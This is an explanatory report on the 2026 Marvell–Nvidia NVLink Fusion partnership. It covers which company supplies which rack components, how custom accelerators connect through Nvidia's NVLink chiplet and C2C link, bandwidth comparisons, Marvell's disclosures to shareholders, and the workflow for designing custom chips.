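# What Marvell and Nvidia each contribute to NVLink Fusion systems under their March 2026 partnership

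## What did Marvell and Nvidia agree to build together in March 2026?

On March 31, 2026, Marvell Technology and Nvidia announced that Marvell would supply custom AI processors and networking for computer racks that use NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between AI chips. Nvidia would supply most of the other parts. The racks fall under NVLink Fusion, a program through which Nvidia lets other companies put their own processors into NVLink racks. Marvell designs data-center chips, including custom processors for large cloud companies. The industry calls the result a semi-custom system, meaning one that combines the customer's own chip with standard parts from a supplier.

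### Why AI systems need many chips and two networks

An AI accelerator is a chip for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly the multiplication of large matrices. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), which Nvidia sells as a standard product. A large model can need more memory than a single current accelerator has. At one byte per parameter, it takes a terabyte to store a trillion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts), and the model needs more memory for the text it is processing. Even a model that fits on one chip may run too slowly there. Operators therefore split the work over many accelerators.

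Splitting a model creates traffic. One layer of a model multiplies an input X by a matrix of weights W. An operator can cut both into n slices, so that each accelerator holds one slice of the weights:

XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + XₙWₙ

Each accelerator computes one term of a sum. The next layer needs the whole sum, so the accelerators have to exchange partial results before any of them can continue. This repeats in layer after layer for every word of the answer, and an accelerator does no useful work while it waits for its neighbors' results.

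Newer kinds of model add to the load. A mixture-of-experts model passes each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks, which sit on different chips. Marvell's chief executive, Matt Murphy, told investors on May 27, 2026 that compute and memory were the main bottlenecks in the early years of generative AI, and that networking matters much more now than it did then because of reasoning models and mixture-of-experts models (Benzinga, *Full Transcript*). Marvell earns much of its money from networking chips, so Murphy had an interest in saying this, but it also follows from the arithmetic.

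Data centers use two kinds of network for this traffic. A scale-up network connects a limited group of accelerators so closely that each can read and write the others' memory, and software can treat the group as one machine. A scale-out network connects many of these groups across the data center, and they exchange messages over it as ordinary servers do.

The NVLink connection that Marvell described for custom chips in 2025 carries up to 1.8 terabytes per second in total, or 0.9 terabytes per second each way. An 800-gigabit-per-second link, common in scale-out networks in 2026, carries 0.1 terabytes per second each way, a ninth as much. Operators try to keep the constant exchange of partial results inside the scale-up group and use the scale-out network for less frequent exchanges.

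Murphy uses "XPU" to mean an accelerator that a chip company designs for one customer. These customers are mostly hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run the largest cloud data centers. A hyperscaler runs a few kinds of AI work in enormous volume. A chip designed for that work can leave out circuits that other buyers would need, and so cost less and use less electricity for each answer. It also makes the hyperscaler less dependent on Nvidia's GPUs and their price. In Marvell's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), Murphy wrote that custom chips had grown from almost nothing to about a quarter of the company's data-center revenue in a few years. That revenue was more than $6 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2026, so custom chips brought in roughly $1.5 billion.

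An XPU needs a good deal of other hardware around it:

- High-bandwidth memory (HBM), in stacks next to the accelerator, holds the model's parameters.
- A CPU, the general-purpose processor of the system, runs the operating system and hands work to the accelerators.
- Scale-up switches pass data among the accelerators of one group.
- A network interface card (NIC) connects a server to the scale-out network.
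- A data processing unit (DPU) takes networking, storage and security work off the CPU.
- Scale-out switches direct traffic between racks.
- Optical links carry data as light over distances that are too long for copper wire.
- The rack supplies power and cooling and holds the cabling.

A hyperscaler that commissions its own XPU also has to design or buy the rest of the system, which Nvidia offers to sell it through NVLink Fusion.

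### The division of work

Marvell and Nvidia announced in a joint press release (Marvell, 2026) that Marvell would provide "custom XPUs and NVLink Fusion compatible scale-up networking". Nvidia would provide what the companies called supporting technologies, which they listed mostly by product name. The table follows their list and gives the usual job of each kind of part.

| Part | Supplier | Job |
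|---|---|---|
| Custom XPU | Marvell | Does the model's arithmetic |
| "NVLink Fusion compatible scale-up networking" | Marvell | Helps join accelerators into one group |
| NVLink interconnect | Nvidia | Carries data between accelerators in a group |
| Vera CPU | Nvidia | Runs the system and feeds the accelerators |
| ConnectX NIC | Nvidia | Connects servers to the scale-out network |
| BlueField DPU | Nvidia | Handles networking, storage and security tasks |
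| Spectrum-X switch | Nvidia | Directs Ethernet traffic between racks |
| "Rack-scale AI compute" | Nvidia | Probably the rack system that houses the parts |

The last entry, "rack-scale AI compute," is vague. It most plausibly means Nvidia's rack design, and perhaps also the GPU racks that a customer would run alongside the semi-custom ones. It can hardly mean the main accelerator, because the XPU replaces the GPU in a semi-custom rack. The companies promised that XPU systems would work with Nvidia's GPUs, its storage and networking platforms, and its LPUs, which are chips for running trained models with very little delay, so a hyperscaler could keep both kinds of rack in one data center.

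The word "supplier" also needs qualifying for Marvell. Marvell's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter that ended on May 2 describes the company as fabless, meaning that it designs and sells chips but outside foundries make them.

When a hyperscaler fills a rack with XPUs, Nvidia loses the GPU sales, but if it is an NVLink Fusion rack, Nvidia can still sell the CPUs, network cards, DPUs and switches. Under the partnership, Marvell can offer customers an XPU with an existing rack design and supply chain.

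### What the 2026 agreement added to the one from 2025

Before the March 2026 partnership, Marvell had already teamed up with Nvidia to offer NVLink Fusion to customers of its custom cloud chips, as it announced on May 18, 2025 (Marvell, 2025). Until then, Nvidia had largely kept NVLink to its own processors. NVLink Fusion opened it to other chips through a chiplet, a small separate piece of silicon that a designer packages with the XPU to handle the NVLink connection, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia invests $2B in Marvell as part of new interconnect partnership* (2026).

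The 2025 offer covered more than the chiplet. Marvell wrote that cloud companies could integrate their XPUs into Nvidia's rack-scale systems and networking, and it also mentioned software. According to that offer, a hyperscaler could have asked Marvell in mid-2025 for an XPU that plugs into an Nvidia rack. For XPUs, the 2026 announcement mostly repeated this offer, with a fuller list of Nvidia's parts.

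Marvell's networking is the new element inside the rack. In 2025, Marvell listed many of its own connection technologies, including silicon photonics and SerDes, the circuits that turn a chip's data into a fast serial signal and back. But it presented them as parts of the custom chip, which would join Nvidia's network. Ten months later, the companies said Marvell would provide scale-up networking as well as the XPU.

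Marvell and Nvidia also extended the partnership beyond NVLink Fusion to silicon photonics and mobile networks. Nvidia paid $2 billion in cash for convertible preferred stock in Marvell, which it can convert into at most about 21.8 million common shares, according to Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026).

### The three pillars

On the May 27 call, Murphy sorted the partnership into three "pillars": optics, NVLink Fusion, and AI for mobile networks.

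The optics work builds on Marvell's long-standing business in chips for optical links. These chips prepare an electrical signal to be sent as light and recover it at the other end. Murphy said the two companies were now extending their relationship to silicon photonics, which means building light-handling components on silicon chips. He expects silicon photonics to become important for scale-up networks, because groups of accelerators are growing and will need more optical connections. So the optics work may well end up in the same racks as the XPUs, though the companies named no optical product for those racks in March.

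Murphy said that with NVLink Fusion, Marvell could now build both custom chips and "networking semiconductors" that connect to Nvidia's systems. Hyperscalers could then mix custom chips with merchant chips, which are standard products sold to many buyers. Murphy also promoted Marvell as "uniquely" placed to bridge the two. But Nvidia's Shar Narasimhan spoke of extending the platform to "partners like Marvell" in the 2025 announcement, which suggests that Nvidia never intended Marvell to be the only partner.

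The mobile-network part of the agreement covers equipment outside the AI rack. A radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network that links phones to the operator through antennas and base stations, and "AI-RAN" means running AI on the same equipment. Marvell is to adapt its Octeon base-station processors to work directly with Nvidia's GPUs, so that an operator can handle 5G or 6G radio signals and AI applications on one set of hardware. This hardware is part of Nvidia's Aerial product family.

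Murphy's progress report on all this was that both teams were "off to the races". He gave no milestones for any of the three.

### What the companies did not specify

Marvell and Nvidia named no customer, delivery date or price in the press release. They listed Nvidia's products by their existing brand names (Vera, ConnectX, BlueField and Spectrum-X) but gave only two general descriptions of Marvell's.

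Murphy said in May that new custom designs start to bring in revenue after about two years of development. A chip that a customer ordered right after the March announcement would therefore arrive around the spring of 2028, and one that began under the 2025 agreement could arrive up to a year earlier. Murphy also said that Marvell's revenue forecast for fiscal 2028, which runs until about the end of January 2028, included little or nothing from scale-up switches, whichever network they serve. Marvell is therefore unlikely to have expected large sales of NVLink-related switches before then.

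The most important gap is that the companies did not say who will build which parts of the network connecting the accelerators. They listed "scale-up networking" from Marvell and "NVLink interconnect" from Nvidia as separate contributions to the same system, but NVLink is itself a scale-up network. The wording could mean that Marvell makes a switch that carries NVLink traffic in place of Nvidia's own. It could equally well mean that Nvidia makes all the switches and Marvell makes smaller parts around them, such as the link circuits on the XPU or the optical connections. Marvell's share of the work would be large if it made the switch and much smaller if it made only the surrounding parts. "Compatible" might even cover a separate Marvell network that connects to Nvidia's at some boundary.

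Murphy came closest to addressing whether Marvell is developing its own NVLink switch when he told investors which scale-up networks he expected customers to adopt. He named NVLink, UALink, an open standard that other companies created to compete with NVLink, and ESUN, an effort to adapt Ethernet to the same job. In the Benzinga transcript, he attributes Marvell's position in UALink and ESUN to switches it developed internally, and its position in NVLink to the partnership with Nvidia. If Marvell were developing an NVLink switch, this would have been a natural place to mention it. But a little earlier he had also spoken of "networking semiconductors" for Nvidia's systems, which include switches, so his remarks don't settle whether Marvell is developing one.

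Part of that list is already out of date. Shilov (2026) reported on December 4, in *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches*, that Marvell had given up its native UALink switches and would concentrate on Ethernet-based scale-up networks, including a version of UALink that runs over Ethernet. Marvell therefore still has a scale-up line that does not depend on NVLink. It is still unclear what Marvell makes for NVLink itself.

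### What Marvell told its shareholders

Marvell disclosed the terms of Nvidia's shares in Marvell in an 8-K, the form US-listed companies use to report important events promptly to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The shares convert to common stock at $91.8355 per share. The filing also sets out their dividend and voting rights, under which Nvidia votes with the other shareholders on everything except the election of directors.

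Marvell named only one agreement with Nvidia in that filing, the one for the share purchase. For the NVLink Fusion work, it attached the press release. It did not use Item 1.01 of Form 8-K, which covers material contracts outside the ordinary course of business. Marvell may regard the commercial terms as ordinary business, since it designs chips for other companies, or it may not have thought them material. The companies may also not have signed a detailed contract by then. The filing does not show which explanation is correct.

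Marvell's quarterly report from May adds little. Its business overview describes the partnership in one sentence, about connecting Marvell's custom XPUs and "compatible scale-up networking" with Nvidia's ecosystem, then discusses the investment. A note on shareholders' equity repeats the stock's terms.

Elsewhere in the report, Marvell put its future commitments for technology services and license fees at $709.3 million and said that the license fees go to "various vendors". If Marvell pays Nvidia to use NVLink, that sum could include the payments, but the figure doesn't show whether it does. It is just as possible that the customer pays Nvidia directly.

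In his letter in Marvell's proxy statement, Murphy called the partnership a clear example of the company's progress and wrote that Nvidia's decision to invest "further validates" Marvell's technology, but he gave no more detail about the partnership. By December, Marvell had reported its results for the quarter that ended in the fall. The report, which the hardware site TechPowerUp reprinted as *Marvell Technology Reports Q3 2027 Financial Results*, includes a note on how the preferred stock from Nvidia's investment affects the calculation of earnings per share, but no revenue figure for NVLink Fusion.

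Marvell has disclosed more about its work with Google than about its work with Nvidia. In August 2026 it disclosed a commercial agreement with Google, dated July 29, for custom chips that work alongside Google's own accelerator, the TPU. In the disclosure, reproduced by Benzinga (2026), Marvell lists the kinds of chip the agreement covers, from inference accelerators to storage, network and memory controllers. In connection with that work, Marvell gave Google a warrant to buy up to about 59 million Marvell shares at $206.58 each. Marvell's March 8-K does not give a date and a list of chips for any commercial agreement with Nvidia.

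## How does a custom chip connect to Nvidia's NVLink?

An XPU in an NVLink Fusion rack can have two fast connections to the chips around it. Nvidia offers an NVLink chiplet that connects the XPU to the rack's NVLink switches and, through them, to the other accelerators in the scale-up group. NVLink-C2C (short for "chip-to-chip") connects the XPU to a CPU. C2C is optional, because a designer can instead use PCIe, the standard connection between CPUs and other hardware in a server.

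### Inside the NVLink chiplet

Nvidia's slide deck for the August 2025 Hot Interconnects conference, *Building Custom AI Infrastructure with NVLink Fusion*, shows the chiplet's layers. In its drawing, the XPU package contains a compute die next to the NVLink chiplet. The compute die has a grid of processing elements (PEs), which do the arithmetic. A network-on-chip, the die's internal wiring and routing circuits, connects the PEs to each other, to the HBM and to the edge of the die.

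The custom chip and Nvidia's chiplet exchange data over UCIe (Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express), an open standard for connecting dies inside one package. Intel introduced it in 2022, according to Intel's Bob Brennan in a post by the chip designer Arm. UCIe's physical layer sends bits over many short parallel wires, and its link layer catches transmission errors. Nvidia says both layers on its chiplet are compatible with the standard.

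UCIe moves the bits, but the two dies also need a common set of messages, such as "read this address" and "here is the data". Nvidia based its messages on CHI, the Coherent Hub Interface, which Arm (2013) announced as a way for its processors to work together in servers and networking equipment. Nvidia calls its own version "CHI-like" and "optimized for NVLink". To pack the messages for the trip between dies, it uses the method from CHI C2C, Arm's extension of CHI to links between chips. (Despite the name, CHI C2C is not the same thing as NVLink-C2C.)

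On the chiplet, a thin layer of logic called a shim translates the CHI-like messages into NVLink messages. The NVLink ports behind the shim each have SerDes circuits that send the data out of the package.

With this arrangement, the XPU's designers don't have to build NVLink circuits or know much about how NVLink works, and Nvidia doesn't have to tell them. Nvidia also argued in a blog post from the same month that an open standard at the boundary leaves customers free to choose other ways of connecting their XPUs. This is true of the lower layers, since a designer who replaced the NVLink chiplet with one for a different network could keep the UCIe wiring. But the designer would probably have to rework the logic that produces the messages, because those messages follow Nvidia's variant of CHI.

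The extra die takes up room in the package, and every message has to cross one more boundary. Nvidia promises low overhead in latency, area and power, but gives no figures in the slides. In *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (2025), Patel, Nishball and Chu of the research firm SemiAnalysis expected the chiplet to add integration and validation work to Trainium4, a future Amazon accelerator, and possibly to delay its NVLink version.

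Nvidia's current GPU, Rubin, has a similar layout, though. According to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), Nvidia moved Rubin's NVLink circuits off the compute dies and onto a separate chiplet. So sending data from the compute die to a chiplet does not in itself put a custom chip at a disadvantage to Rubin, although Nvidia may have tuned its own version more closely.

### Following one read to the edge of the package

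Suppose that a PE on XPU A needs a number that sits in the HBM of XPU B, elsewhere in the rack.

1. The PE on XPU A executes a load, the ordinary instruction for reading memory, with the address of the number. Nvidia's management software has already set up the address map, so that some addresses mean A's own memory and others mean memory on other XPUs.
2. The network-on-chip routes the request by its address. A request for A's own memory would go to the local HBM. This one goes to the UCIe interface at the edge of the compute die.
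3. Logic at the interface puts the request into CHI-like form and packs it for the crossing. The message has to include the address and some kind of tag, so that A can match the answer to the request when it comes back.
4. The UCIe wires carry the packet to the chiplet, which unpacks it.
5. The shim converts the request into an NVLink request addressed to XPU B.
6. An NVLink port passes the request to its SerDes, and the signal leaves the package on its way to a switch.

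The switch forwards the request to XPU B, where it passes through the same layers in reverse order, and the number returns by a similar route. Nvidia has shown the order of the blocks but not the packet formats, so the tag and the exact point where the hardware works out which XPU holds an address are assumptions based on how such systems usually work.

None of this requires a program running on XPU B. On an ordinary network, software at the other end typically receives a message, finds the data and sends a reply.

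### Loads, block copies, atomics and collectives

Loads, and the store instructions that write to memory, suit small pieces of data whose addresses a program only works out as it runs. But a remote read takes much longer than a local one, and the PE sits idle unless it has other work to do in the meantime.

For large transfers, an XPU can use a DMA (direct memory access) engine, a circuit that copies blocks of memory. The program specifies a source, a destination and a length, and the PEs keep computing during the copy. For example, an XPU could fetch the next slice of a model's data while it multiplies the current one.

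Some jobs need atomic operations as well as ordinary reads and writes. Suppose that two XPUs each add 1 to a shared counter that stands at 5. If both read the 5 before either writes, both write back 6 and one addition is lost. An atomic operation does the read, the addition and the write as one step that nothing else can interrupt, so the counter ends at 7. Programs use such counters to track, for example, how many accelerators have finished their part of a layer.

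Collective operations involve a group of accelerators, for example to add up the partial results of a split matrix multiplication. Nvidia's switches can add these results in transit and send out the total, so the accelerators don't have to exchange them and each do the addition. The chiplet also supports collective operations, so an XPU can use the switch's arithmetic.

Nvidia lets the XPU's designers decide how much of this their PEs can use directly. They can expose other XPUs' memory only to the DMA engines, or build access to it into the PEs themselves. The DMA-only design is simpler. The PEs work only on local memory, and software has to plan every transfer in advance, which is manageable when a model moves data in a regular pattern. With direct access from the PEs, a program can fetch remote data whenever it needs it, but the PEs have to track many unfinished remote reads at once. That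 takes circuits and die area that could otherwise be used for arithmetic.

The choice also affects how much an XPU gains from NVLink over a rival network. Nvidia's *How XPUs Meet a World-Class AI Factory* (August 2026) states that transfers between XPUs over NVLink have a third of the latency of "off-the-shelf Ethernet" and ten times the packet rate. A high packet rate matters more to an XPU whose PEs send many small reads and writes than to one that moves large blocks by DMA. Nvidia did not name an Ethernet product or give latencies in nanoseconds, so a designer could not use these ratios to compare NVLink with a particular alternative.

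### How much data the chiplet carries

Nvidia rates NVLink by bandwidth per accelerator, and it adds the two directions together.

| NVLink generation | Advertised, per accelerator | Each way |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink 5 | 1.8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| NVLink 6 | 3.6 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| NVLink 7 (planned) | 5.4 TB/s | 2.7 TB/s, if Nvidia counts the same way |

Converge Digest's *Marvell Partners with NVIDIA on NVLink Fusion* (2025) describes the first chiplet's 1.8 TB/s as bidirectional, and Nvidia's NVLink product page describes the 3.6 TB/s the same way. The NVLink 7 figure comes from the chiplet roadmap in the Hot Interconnects slides.

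Nvidia lists NVLink 6 bandwidth as 3.6 TB/s per XPU on its NVLink Fusion product page, but gave it as "3 TB/s per XPU" in a September 2026 post about the chip company d-Matrix. The 3 is most likely a rounded figure or a slip, because 3.6 fits the total of about 260 TB/s that Nvidia advertises for a rack (72 × 3.6).

The advertised 3.6 TB/s for NVLink 6 counts both directions. An XPU that only reads large amounts of remote data sends small requests and receives the data, so it can receive at most 1.8 TB/s. Its total traffic gets close to 3.6 TB/s only when it sends about as much as it receives.

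Whether a bandwidth figure counts one direction or both also matters when comparing chips. Patel and colleagues give Amazon's Trainium3 a scale-up bandwidth of 1.2 TB/s, counting one direction. NVLink 5's advertised 1.8 TB/s counts both directions, so the comparable figure is 0.9 TB/s. Trainium3 is therefore a third faster, although the published figures make it look a third slower.

Nvidia doubled the bandwidth in NVLink 6 by sending and receiving signals over the same wires. Fast links normally use separate wires for each direction. As Patel and colleagues explain, NVLink 6 sends 200 gigabits per second in each direction at the same time over a single pair of conductors. The circuit at each end subtracts its own outgoing signal to recover the incoming one. Nvidia calls this a 400G SerDes, adding the two directions together.

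A Rubin GPU has 36 NVLink links that together carry 3.6 TB/s, so each link carries 100 gigabytes per second in total, or 400 gigabits per second each way. Two such wires per link, at 200 gigabits per second each way, would provide exactly that. Patel and colleagues think this already pushes copper close to its practical limit, which is one reason companies such as Marvell are working on optical connections.

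### NVLink-C2C and the CPU

The CPU in a semi-custom system has its own memory, which is slower than HBM but much larger. Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia's Vera CPU supports up to 1.5 terabytes, about five times the 288 gigabytes of HBM on a Rubin GPU.

Over PCIe, a program usually treats the CPU's memory and the accelerator's memory as separate, and copies data from one to the other. These copies can go out of date. Processors also keep copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories next to their cores. If the CPU has a value in its cache and an accelerator then changes that value in memory, the CPU will keep using the old one unless hardware or software updates or discards the cached copy.

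A coherent connection uses hardware to keep the two chips' cached copies of data consistent. When one chip changes a value, the hardware updates the other chip's copy or marks it invalid, so the next read returns the new value. The two chips can then work on the same data without software that copies it back and forth and tracks which version is current. PCIe alone does not provide full coherence between a CPU and an accelerator, but CXL, a standard that runs over the same wiring, adds it.

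Nvidia describes C2C as coherent. For traffic between XPUs through the chiplet, it lists reads, writes, atomics and collectives, which is a weaker guarantee. An XPU can read the current value from another's memory, but that doesn't mean the hardware keeps every XPU's cached copies up to date. CHI stands for Coherent Hub Interface, but Nvidia uses only a CHI-like protocol there, so the name doesn't show that this traffic is coherent.

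C2C also carries more data than a normal PCIe slot. It runs at 1.8 TB/s on the Vera Rubin generation, up from 900 GB/s on Grace Hopper, and *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) specifies that both figures are bidirectional. Vera Rubin's C2C therefore carries 900 GB/s each way. A 16-lane PCIe Gen 6 connection, the usual size for an accelerator, carries 128 GB/s each way, at 64 gigabits per second per lane. C2C carries about seven times as much, equivalent to about 112 lanes. This agrees with Nvidia's slides, which rate the link at more than 100 lanes of PCIe Gen 6.

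However, one Vera CPU serves two GPUs in Nvidia's rack. Chu and colleagues give 1.8 TB/s for both the CPU and the GPU, so it is unclear whether two accelerators would have to share that bandwidth. Even without sharing, an XPU could read the CPU's memory at only 0.9 TB/s, while the target for Rubin's HBM is 22 TB/s. The CPU's memory therefore works best as overflow space for data that the XPU needs less often.

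In August 2026, Nvidia wrote that C2C is up to six times as energy-efficient as a PCIe interface. Its product page, *NVLink-C2C*, specifies that the comparison is with a PCIe Gen 6 PHY (the circuits that send and receive signals) on Nvidia's chips. At best, then, C2C's circuits use a sixth of the energy per bit. The comparison excludes the XPU's arithmetic and memory, which use far more power than the link. Nvidia also claims up to 3.5 times the area efficiency, which would leave more of the die's edge for other connections.

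Nvidia qualifies both numbers with the phrase "with advanced packaging", which usually means mounting dies very close together on a shared base with extremely fine wiring. In Nvidia's own racks, Vera and Rubin are in separate packages on one circuit board. If a semi-custom system has the same layout, C2C may well still use less energy than PCIe, but there is no good reason to assume the full factor of six.

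When Nvidia first opened C2C to other companies' chips in March 2022, it claimed 25 times the energy efficiency and 90 times the area efficiency of PCIe, Converge Digest reported. Those figures used the older PCIe Gen 5 as the baseline, so the drop from 25 to 6 doesn't mean that C2C got worse.

The location of the C2C circuits on the XPU is less clear. In CRN's *Nvidia Reveals Offering To Build Semi-Custom AI Systems With Hyperscalers* (May 2025), Nvidia's Dion Harris describes a single I/O chiplet that connects the accelerator to the NVLink switch and, over C2C, to the CPU. Nvidia's Hot Interconnects slides from three months later show only NVLink ports on the chiplet and list C2C separately, as a design for the customer to integrate. On Rubin, the NVLink and C2C circuits are on separate chiplets. Nvidia may have simplified its May description or changed the plan afterward.

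### Connecting a custom CPU to Nvidia's GPUs

A customer can instead keep Nvidia's GPUs and replace the CPU. The custom CPU then needs only C2C, with no NVLink chiplet, because the GPUs have their own connections to the NVLink switches.

To connect a custom CPU, Nvidia offers C2C as IP, a ready-made circuit design that one company licenses to another. Part of it is "soft" IP, logic written as code that the CPU's designers can turn into circuits for their own manufacturing process. The rest is an optimized design for the input and output circuits. The C2C blocks connect to the CPU's internal network through ports that use Arm's CHI interface, so a CPU that already uses CHI needs fewer changes.

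Once the chips are connected, the CPU and the GPU can both access all of the memory. Each keeps its own memory model, the rules for the order in which other processors see its reads and writes, so CPU programs don't have to follow the GPU's rules. Atomic operations defined by either one also work across the link.

PCIe would also work here, but Nvidia recommends C2C for the best performance. Several CPU companies have taken up the offer. *Arm joins Nvidia's NVLink Fusion ecosystem* (Harris, Tom's Hardware, 2025) reports that Arm is building the IP into its designs so that its customers can connect their CPUs to Nvidia's GPUs. By September 2026, Nvidia listed support for Arm, x86 and RISC-V processors.

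Nvidia has expanded the chip combinations it allows. In May 2025, Harris described two configurations, a custom CPU with Nvidia GPUs or a custom accelerator with an Nvidia CPU, and called them "a starting point". By August, Nvidia was also offering systems in which both chips are custom. Marvell's partnership is built around Nvidia's Vera CPU, so a Marvell XPU that uses C2C will most likely connect to a Vera.

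### Who designs and makes the chiplet

Nvidia designs the NVLink chiplet. Harris told CRN in May 2025 that the company had already "taped out" the design, meaning that it had finished it and was ready to send it for manufacture. In its August 2025 blog post, Nvidia wrote that it provides the chiplet that bridges UCIe and NVLink, and that the customer's chip needs a UCIe interface to connect to it. In December, when Amazon adopted NVLink Fusion for Trainium4, Nvidia wrote that customers can "drop the chiplet into their custom ASIC designs". (An ASIC is a chip for one particular use, such as an XPU.)

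This suggests that customers receive a finished chiplet and package it with their own compute die. The hardware site ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion Tapped for Future AWS Trainium4 Deployments* also treats the chiplet as a product that Nvidia can sell, along with the switches. But the same article describes NVLink Fusion as a block of IP, and Nvidia's Ian Buck has described it as both IP and chiplets. C2C for custom CPUs is clearly IP. Nvidia has not explained whether a customer could also license the chiplet's design and have it made elsewhere.

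Nvidia has not named the outside foundry that makes this chiplet. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Adds Samsung Foundry to NVLink Fusion Ecosystem for Custom Silicon Manufacturing* (2025) describes Samsung's role as designing and making customers' CPUs and XPUs, so it does not identify the chiplet's manufacturer. TSMC is a reasonable guess because it makes Rubin. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPU, Vera CPU rumors* also reports a rumor that TSMC would make Rubin's I/O die, but that is a different part, and the source is weak.

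If an XPU uses Nvidia's chiplet, SerDes designed by Nvidia send the NVLink signals out of the package, so Marvell's own SerDes are not needed for that job. Marvell would still have to provide the UCIe interface and the message logic on the compute die. Nvidia lists "NVLink SERDES" separately from the chiplets among the technologies that NVLink Fusion opens to customers, so a partner might be able to build NVLink circuits into its own chip instead of using the chiplet, though Nvidia has not described anyone doing so.

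The chiplet's basic function has not changed since 2025. In an August 2026 post, Nvidia still described it as the bridge between custom XPUs and the NVLink network, with C2C as the connection to the CPU. The new offering in that post was NVHBM, a custom base layer for the XPU's memory stacks that is separate from the chiplet.

The circuits inside the chiplet must have changed, however. The version that Marvell and Nvidia described in May 2025 ran at NVLink 5's 1.8 TB/s, while the one for Trainium4 uses NVLink 6, which has twice the bandwidth and new two-way signaling. The connection to the compute die also has to carry twice as much data, so an XPU designer can't get the full speed just by swapping in the new chiplet. Nvidia has not published an updated diagram of the layers. Since a custom chip takes about two years to develop, an XPU ordered from Marvell in 2026 would probably use NVLink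 6 or later.

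## Who designs which parts of the custom accelerator?

The compute die and memory stacks take up most of an XPU's package, and the NVLink chiplet is only a small part. Marvell designs part of these components and manufactures none of them. The customer usually decides what the chip has to do and designs much of the arithmetic logic. Marvell adds proven circuits for memory and communication, turns the design into a layout that a factory can print, and sells the customer the finished chips.

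Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) describes the compute die as the one part of a custom accelerator that hyperscalers insist on owning.

### From specification to volume production

Marvell offers help at every stage, from system architecture to manufacturing and delivery, according to Quartr's *Marvell Technology (MRVL) Investor Update summary* (2026), which covers Marvell's June 2025 investor event. Customers buy different amounts of this help, and Marvell has not published how the work is split for any XPU. The table therefore shows a typical division of work in the chip industry.

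| Step | Customer | Marvell | Foundry and packaging firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Sets the workloads, memory size and power limit | Estimates die area, speed and cost | Provide data on their processes |
| Logic design | Writes the logic for the processing elements | Supplies memory and communication circuits, and sometimes more of the logic | Little |
| Physical design | Checks speed and power against the specification | Places and wires the circuits, and designs the package | Set the rules that a layout must follow |
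| First chips | Prepares its software | Sends out the final layout | Make the wafers and assemble the packages |
| Testing | Runs its own models on the chips | Finds and fixes hardware faults | Make corrected chips if necessary |
| Volume production | Orders chips and installs them in servers | Buys manufacturing capacity, checks quality and delivers | Make and package the chips |

The specification settles many of the later trade-offs. Suppose a hyperscaler wants a chip to run a trained model for many users. The chip will read the model's parameters from memory over and over, so the hyperscaler might ask for more HBM stacks and accept slower arithmetic. Marvell then works out whether the stacks fit around the die and how much they would add to the chip's cost and power use.

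Engineers write the logic as code that defines what each circuit does at every tick of the chip's clock. They spend much of the project simulating it, because a mistake found after the foundry has made the chip can delay the project by months. For an NVLink Fusion system, this code includes the interface to Nvidia's chiplet, so the customer has to choose its scale-up network early.

In physical design, software converts the code into logic gates, and engineers arrange the gates so that every signal arrives on time. They then send the layout to the foundry, which makes masks, the patterns for printing circuits onto silicon wafers. Processing the wafers takes several months. A packaging firm or the foundry itself then mounts the dies and memory stacks together. YesPress' *Marvell Technology*, a short company profile, names TSMC as one of Marvell's foundries.

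The customer can often use software to work around a small fault in the chip. A serious fault requires a respin, in which the foundry makes new masks and another batch of wafers.

Murphy's figure of about two years from a new design to first revenue covers all of this. Customers can still get new chips more often than every two years because Marvell works on several generations at once. In spring 2025, it had one XPU line in high-volume production for a US hyperscaler, a 3-nanometer successor scheduled for 2026, and a further generation in early design, according to Futurum Group's *Marvell Q1 FY 2026 Results Driven by Custom Silicon*.

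### Who pays for the engineering

The salaries, software, masks and test chips needed to design a chip cost the same whether the customer later buys a thousand chips or a million. The industry calls these costs non-recurring engineering, or NRE. Marvell and its customers share them, and Marvell records the customer's share as a reduction in its own operating expenses, Quartr reports. If a design hypothetically cost $300 million and the customer paid $200 million, Marvell would report $100 million in expenses and no revenue until it shipped chips.

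Marvell has to earn back its share of the development cost from chip sales, so it can lose money if the customer cancels or scales down the program. It also develops general circuit designs years before any customer needs them and spreads that cost over many programs.

### Marvell's building blocks

When Marvell (2025) first offered NVLink Fusion to its customers, it listed the technologies it could put into a custom chip, most of which move or store data.

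SerDes circuits carry data out of the package. At the June 2025 event, Marvell listed versions that run at 224 and 448 gigabits per second. A chip with faster SerDes needs fewer of them. NVLink 6 carries 1.8 terabytes (14,400 gigabits) per second each way, which takes 72 lanes at 200 gigabits of useful data per second or 36 at 400. Nvidia's chiplet has its own SerDes for NVLink, but Marvell's could still handle other connections, such as PCIe links to a network card.

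SerDes are also one reason a customer might pay for an outside design company, because they depend on analog circuits that engineers have to redesign for each new manufacturing process. Marvell's Will Chu said in a theCUBE interview, reported in *AI architectures advance as Marvell powers data centers* (Albertson, 2026), that the company skipped the 7-nanometer generation around 2018 to get to 5 nanometers sooner, and has since moved on to 3 nanometers, 2 nanometers and 14 angstroms (1.4 nanometers). A customer that wants a 2-nanometer XPU can use the circuits Marvell has already developed for that process.

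Die-to-die links connect separate pieces of silicon inside the package. The machines that print advanced chips can expose at most about 858 square millimeters at a time, so designers build a larger XPU from several dies. The short wires between the dies use less energy per bit than SerDes. The UCIe connection to Nvidia's chiplet is a die-to-die link.

Processing elements also need some memory on their own die. This memory, called SRAM, is much faster than HBM, but each bit usually takes six transistors, so a gigabyte takes roughly 50 billion. Marvell has designed its own SRAM for 2-nanometer chips. According to Quartr, it has 17 times the bandwidth of "standard solutions" and uses 66% less standby power (the power memory needs just to hold its data). Quartr doesn't name a product for comparison, so it is hard to estimate from these figures how much faster a whole XPU would run.

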